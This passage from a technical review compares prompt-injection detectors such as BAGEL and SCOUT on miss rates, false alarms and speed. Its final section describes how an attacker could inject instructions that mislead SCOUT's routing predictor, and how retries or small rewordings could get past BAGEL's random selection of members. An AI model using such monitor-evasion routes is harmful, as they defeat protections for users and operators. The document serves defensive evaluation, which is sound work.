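Of those prompts, 2,000 were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.95. BAGEL's F1 of 0.92 could mean that it caught 85% of the attacks with no false alarms, or that it caught 94% but also flagged every harmless prompt. In either case, the new member helped against the new attacks, because the old version's F1 of 0.70 means that it caught between 54% and 60% of them. The improvement was smaller when BAGEL consulted more members, most of which had not been trained on such prompts.

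This test doesn't show how the addition affected BAGEL's performance on older attacks. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, did examine this and reported that F1 stayed at 0.92 or above as the team introduced nine datasets. But the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. That version of BAGEL missed 9.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless prompts. In the current version, the test prompts come from five datasets that none of the nine members trained on, and BAGEL misses 34.2% of attacks and wrongly flags 30.7% of harmless prompts. The team also changed the router between versions, but the drop in performance resembles the one Fomin found when testing probes on unfamiliar datasets.

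Adding a member leaves the parameters of the others unchanged, so they can't forget what they have learned. It can still weaken the system if BAGEL picks five members at random, because each member is then less likely to be included. If only one of nine members recognises a certain attack, BAGEL includes that member 56% of the time. This falls to 50% with ten members and 25% with 20.

A router can prevent this if it chooses well, but the operator has to retrain it every time a detector is added. The retrained router may send old kinds of attack to different detectors, so the operator also has to keep examples of earlier attacks and test the whole system again. This is still far less work than retraining a large model.

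Each new detector also needs a large and varied enough set of examples, which Hassan and colleagues acknowledge may take time to collect. The smallest of their nine datasets had 1,042 prompts. Generating variants of a few real attacks, as Sangfor does, could reduce that time.

### BAGEL's false alarms

Hassan and colleagues compared BAGEL with other detectors on 5,340 prompts from the five unfamiliar datasets. The other detectors included ShieldGemma, a released filter with 2 billion parameters, and OpenAI's moderation service, which checks text for harmful content. The team also adapted StruQ, a method that normally trains a model to ignore injections, by flagging any input that made the StruQ model behave unexpectedly. The last column below is calculated from the two error rates.

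| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Precision if one prompt in 1,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five random members | 34.2% | 30.7% | 0.757 | 0.675 | 0.21% |
| BAGEL, router and three members | 32.5% | 28.8% | 0.772 | 0.694 | 0.23% |
| ShieldGemma | 43.1% | 6.8% | 0.717 | 0.751 | 0.83% |
| OpenAI moderation | 52.8% | 8.9% | 0.631 | 0.692 | 0.53% |
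| StruQ as a detector | 6.5% | 73.2% | 0.880 | 0.602 | 0.13% |
| Flagging everything | 0% | 100% | 0.886 | 0.500 | 0.10% |

Nearly 80% of the test prompts were malicious, so a detector that flags everything gets a high F1. Hassan and colleagues point this out when they set aside StruQ's high score. BAGEL has the best F1 of the remaining detectors, as they claim, but this comparison has the same problem. BAGEL catches more attacks than ShieldGemma mainly because it flags many more prompts, both malicious and benign. ShieldGemma is clearly ahead on balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the share of attacks.

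If one prompt in 1,000 were malicious, about one in 470 alerts from BAGEL's five random members would be real, compared with about one in 120 from ShieldGemma. Neither is good enough to block prompts automatically at these settings, but BAGEL would waste much more of a reviewer's time.

One of the team's two replies is that the harmless prompts were unusually hard, since at least 19% of them (210 of 1,097) imitate the wording of jailbreaks. However, BAGEL with five random members wrongly flagged about 337 harmless prompts. Even if these included all 210 imitations, BAGEL would still have flagged about 127 of the other 887, or 14%. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer of the same prompts.

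The other reply is that an operator can adjust the thresholds to reduce false alarms. This is fair, because the team chose them to maximise F1. But the comparison gives only one setting for each detector, so the team would still need to show how many attacks BAGEL catches when it flags only 6.8% of harmless prompts, as ShieldGemma does.

The router results are more encouraging. With the router, three members did slightly better than five random ones on every measure in the table. The advantage disappeared once BAGEL used eight or nine members, because a random selection of that size nearly always includes the one the router would choose.

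BAGEL did less well when attackers spread a request over several turns. The team trained BAGEL's members only on single prompts, then tested it without the router on 2,400 conversations, slightly under half of them malicious. With five members classifying each conversation as a whole, BAGEL missed 10.6% of the attacks but flagged 74.8% of the harmless conversations. Its F1 was 0.660, barely above the score of about 0.65 it would get by flagging every conversation.

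Using all nine of BAGEL's members raised F1 to 0.704 and reduced the false alarm rate to 50.8%. Checking each turn separately increased false alarms, because one flagged turn flagged the whole conversation. ToxicDetector, which reads the internal states of a model with 7 billion parameters, missed 48.6% of the attacks but flagged 6.7% of the harmless conversations, so its balanced accuracy was higher than BAGEL's (0.72 against 0.67).

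### Why a detector's own confidence is a poor guide

Instead of using a trained router, a system could run a small detector first and escalate the prompts that the detector classifies with low confidence. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 47,611 prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. Prompt Guard 2, the classifier that BAGEL's members start from, missed 93% of the attacks at its default threshold. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.011, which means the classifier rated them as almost certainly harmless.

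The team then rescaled the scores to make them more realistic, which raised that average to 0.287. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help separate attacks from harmless text. To bring the combined miss rate down to 1%, the system had to escalate 91.9% of all prompts, and it still wrongly flagged 40.6% of the harmless ones.

These figures are probably worse than an operator would see in practice. The target was strict, the team had set the reviewer to flag almost anything suspicious, and 88% of the test prompts were attacks. On such a test, any system whose first detector misses most attacks would have to escalate a very large share of the prompts. The low scores of the missed attacks are evidence that applies more generally, and they agree with Biswas's results.

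### How SCOUT chooses detectors

In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose choosing detectors by how well they did on similar past prompts. Their system has seven fast detectors, including keyword rules, a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier and a tool that examines how a model distributes its attention. It also has one slow detector, GPT-4o acting as a judge.

Before using the system, the team ran every detector on 400 example prompts called anchors and recorded each verdict, whether it was right and how long it took. These records are the detector's fingerprint. If Maria's application used SCOUT, the planted email would go through the following steps:

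1. SCOUT finds the ten anchors most like the email in structure, such as other emails with a hidden instruction, whatever their topic.
2. A language model with 4 billion parameters, called the predictor, reads the email and a detector's records on the five closest anchors. It predicts whether that detector will classify the email correctly and how long it will take. It does this for all eight detectors.
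3. SCOUT runs the fast detectors that the predictor expects to be right. If there are none, it sends the email straight to the judge.
4. The chosen detectors vote. Each vote has a weight based on the detector's accuracy, with 60% of the weight from the ten similar anchors and 40% from all 400.
5. If the votes agree strongly enough, SCOUT accepts the result. Otherwise, it asks the judge, provided that the predictor expects the judge to be right. If not, the vote stands.

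In the vote, let *w*<sub>i</sub> be the weight of detector *i*, and let *y*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if it flags the email and 0 if it doesn't. The result is:

*v* = (sum of *w*<sub>i</sub> × *y*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (sum of *w*<sub>i</sub>)

SCOUT accepts the vote if either *v* or 1 − *v* is at least *τ*, a threshold the operator sets. Zhang and colleagues mainly use 0.875. Suppose two detectors with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 flag the planted email and a third, with a weight of 0.3, doesn't. Then *v* is 1.7 ÷ 2.0 = 0.85, and SCOUT sends the email to the judge. If the third detector's weight were 0.2, *v* would be about 0.89 and SCOUT would block the email without using the judge.

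### Accuracy and time compared with a single judge

The team tested SCOUT on 450 prompts, of which 255 were attacks. They deliberately included many attacks hidden in long web pages, emails and code.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts accepted | Total time for 450 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 65.1% | 73.3% | 0.1 seconds |
| DeBERTa classifier | 23.1% | 67.2% | 9 seconds |
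| GPT-4o judge | 11.8% | 97.9% | 656 seconds |
| SCOUT, *τ* = 0.55 | 10.6% | 79.5% | 87 seconds |
| SCOUT, *τ* = 0.875 | 6.3% | 92.8% | 395 seconds |

The judge was the most accurate single detector, but it missed 21% of attacks that misused an agent's tools, while DeBERTa missed none. DeBERTa missed more of the hidden attacks, 36% against the judge's 14%. Its success on tool misuse may partly reflect how much it flags, since it also rejected a third of the harmless prompts.

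SCOUT missed about half as many attacks as the judge and took 40% less time, but its acceptance rate for harmless prompts was 5.1 percentage points lower. Across 450 prompts, it caught 14 more attacks but raised ten more false alarms, so it classified only four more prompts correctly. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, SCOUT would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the judge about 24.

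Nearly all of SCOUT's false alarms came from the fast detectors. They classified 73 of the harmless prompts without the judge and wrongly flagged 13 of them. The judge examined the other 122 and wrongly flagged one. An operator could probably remove most of the false alarms by having the judge confirm every block, though this would take more time and the judge might let some real attacks through.

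The time saving is a stronger result than the accuracy gain, but it might shrink a little in ordinary use, because most real traffic is harmless and SCOUT escalated 63% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 57% of all test prompts. By comparison, Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic.

The predictor writes about 110 tokens for each of eight detectors, or 880 tokens per prompt. At roughly 8 billion operations per token, that takes about 7 trillion operations, almost twice as many as a judge of similar size would need to read a 500-token email. The predictor is still fast because the software processes the eight predictions together.

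Much of SCOUT's advantage comes from combining the fast detectors with a judge, which a simpler system can also do. Zhang and colleagues tried a cascade in which all seven fast detectors vote and the judge decides the uncertain cases. It missed 9.0% of attacks and took 463 seconds. A version that used the predictor but gave every vote equal weight missed 7.8% and took 516 seconds. SCOUT's full method caught four to seven more attacks out of 255 than these simpler versions and was 15% to 23% faster. This improvement is useful but small for such a complicated system.

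The team also chose *τ* using results on these same 450 prompts, which probably inflates SCOUT's measured performance. They then ran SCOUT with the same settings on 1,000 prompts from each of three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attacks missed, judge → SCOUT | Harmless prompts accepted, judge → SCOUT | Total time, judge → SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 4.4% → 2.6% | 83.2% → 96.8% | 1,654 → 309 seconds |
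| IPI | 14.4% → 12.8% | 95.0% → 93.0% | 1,504 → 915 seconds |
| IHEval | 0.8% → 13.8% | 62.6% → 82.6% | 1,476 → 524 seconds |

SCOUT was much faster than the judge on all three benchmarks. BIPIA was the only one on which it both missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms, and it had an advantage there because several of its fast detectors had been trained on other BIPIA examples. On IHEval, which tests conflicts between more and less trusted instructions, SCOUT missed many more attacks than the judge but raised far fewer false alarms.

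Zhang and colleagues also trained a single model of the predictor's size to label prompts directly. It labelled 97.3% of the 450 prompts correctly, compared with 93.3% for SCOUT, and missed only 2.4% of the attacks. On the three other benchmarks, it missed between 53% and 75% of attacks. This is some of the best evidence for combining different detectors, since the single model did better than SCOUT on familiar prompts but much worse on unfamiliar ones. But SCOUT, unlike the single model, can send difficult prompts to GPT-4o, so a cascade of the single model and GPT-4o would have been a fairer comparison.

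The 16 attacks that SCOUT missed were as dangerous as the rest. All 16 succeeded when the team passed them to a small agent with simulated tools. Without any defence, 252 of the 255 attacks succeeded.

### Adding detectors to SCOUT

An operator can add a detector to SCOUT without retraining anything. The new detector only has to process the 400 anchors to get a fingerprint, and the predictor can then use its records. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two different judges by adding DistilBERT, here trained as an injection classifier, and then InstructDetector, which reads a model's internal states. They left every setting unchanged.

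| Judge | Fast detectors | Attacks missed, of 255 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 195 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original seven | 16 | 14 | 395 seconds |
| GPT-4o | DistilBERT added | 22 | 13 | 416 seconds |
| GPT-4o | Both added | 26 | 10 | 436 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | Original seven | 28 | 18 | 413 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | DistilBERT added | 36 | 21 | 404 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | Both added | 36 | 17 | 431 seconds |

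With GPT-4o, adding both detectors raised the miss rate from 6.3% to 10.2%, which removed most of SCOUT's advantage over the judge alone. False alarms fell from 14 to 10, so Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a different balance between safety and usefulness. That is partly right, but total errors rose from 30 to 36. With GPT-5.1, adding DistilBERT increased both misses and false alarms. The numbers are small, but they are evidence that adding a detector can make the combined system worse at catching attacks, even when the existing detectors don't change.

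The new detectors were weak on their own, missing 44% and 55% of the attacks. A detector that misses an attack votes that the prompt is harmless, and if the predictor wrongly rates that detector as reliable, its vote can outweigh those of better detectors. Fingerprints may not be enough to prevent this. Records from similar anchors raised an untrained predictor's accuracy on the fast detectors only from 64.9% to 65.5%, while the trained predictor reached 73.9%. Much of SCOUT's ability to choose detectors seems to come from training, which operators skip when they add a detector.

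An operator could test each candidate first and reject any that makes the whole system worse. Retraining the predictor might also help, but its original training took about 65 hours on one A100 processor, so regular retraining would remove much of the convenience.

### Adding more judges

Capable detectors, as well as weak ones, can make a combination worse. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, combined up to four capable models as judges. They used 770 harmless prompts from the Singapore government's chatbots and 159 software-generated attacks. Each judge gave a score from 0 to 1, and the system compared a weighted average of the scores with a threshold. They chose the weights and threshold on four-fifths of the prompts and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times.

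| Judges combined | Combinations tested | Better than their best smaller combination | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | – | 0.880 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| Three | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| Four | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

Only 17% of these prompts were attacks, so flagging everything would give an F1 of just 0.29, which makes F1 more informative here than in the BAGEL comparison. Adding a second judge helped a little at best, a third hardly at all, and a fourth never. The most accurate judges were not always the most useful additions. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.1 raised F1 slightly, while adding Gemini 3 Flash, which was better on its own, lowered it.

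Le and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting signals from the extra judges. Another likely cause is the small number of attacks, about 127, available for learning the weights. A system with perfect weights could ignore an unhelpful judge, but weights learned from so few attacks may partly fit chance patterns. If so, each added judge would increase the amount of data needed to combine them well. The Singapore government uses a single fast judge for its chatbots, and Le and colleagues suggest the combination of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini for labelling data offline, where delay matters less.

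### Attacks on the router

A router is another component that attackers can target. SCOUT's predictor is a language model that reads the suspicious email, so, like a judge, it could be vulnerable to instructions in the email. An attacker could exploit this without changing any detector's verdict, by making the predictor rate the one detector that recognises the attack as unreliable. Making it rate the judge as unreliable could also work, since SCOUT doesn't escalate an uncertain vote to a judge that is predicted to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks on the router, so SCOUT's miss rate of 6.3% applies only to attacks that don't target the router.

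BAGEL selects members at random, which makes it harder to predict which ones will examine a prompt, but an attacker can try again. If only one of nine members detects an attack and BAGEL picks five for each attempt, it leaves that member out 44% of the time. Over three attempts, the chance that at least one avoids that member is about 83%. An operator could make BAGEL choose the same members whenever it receives the same text, but the attacker could get a new selection by changing a word.
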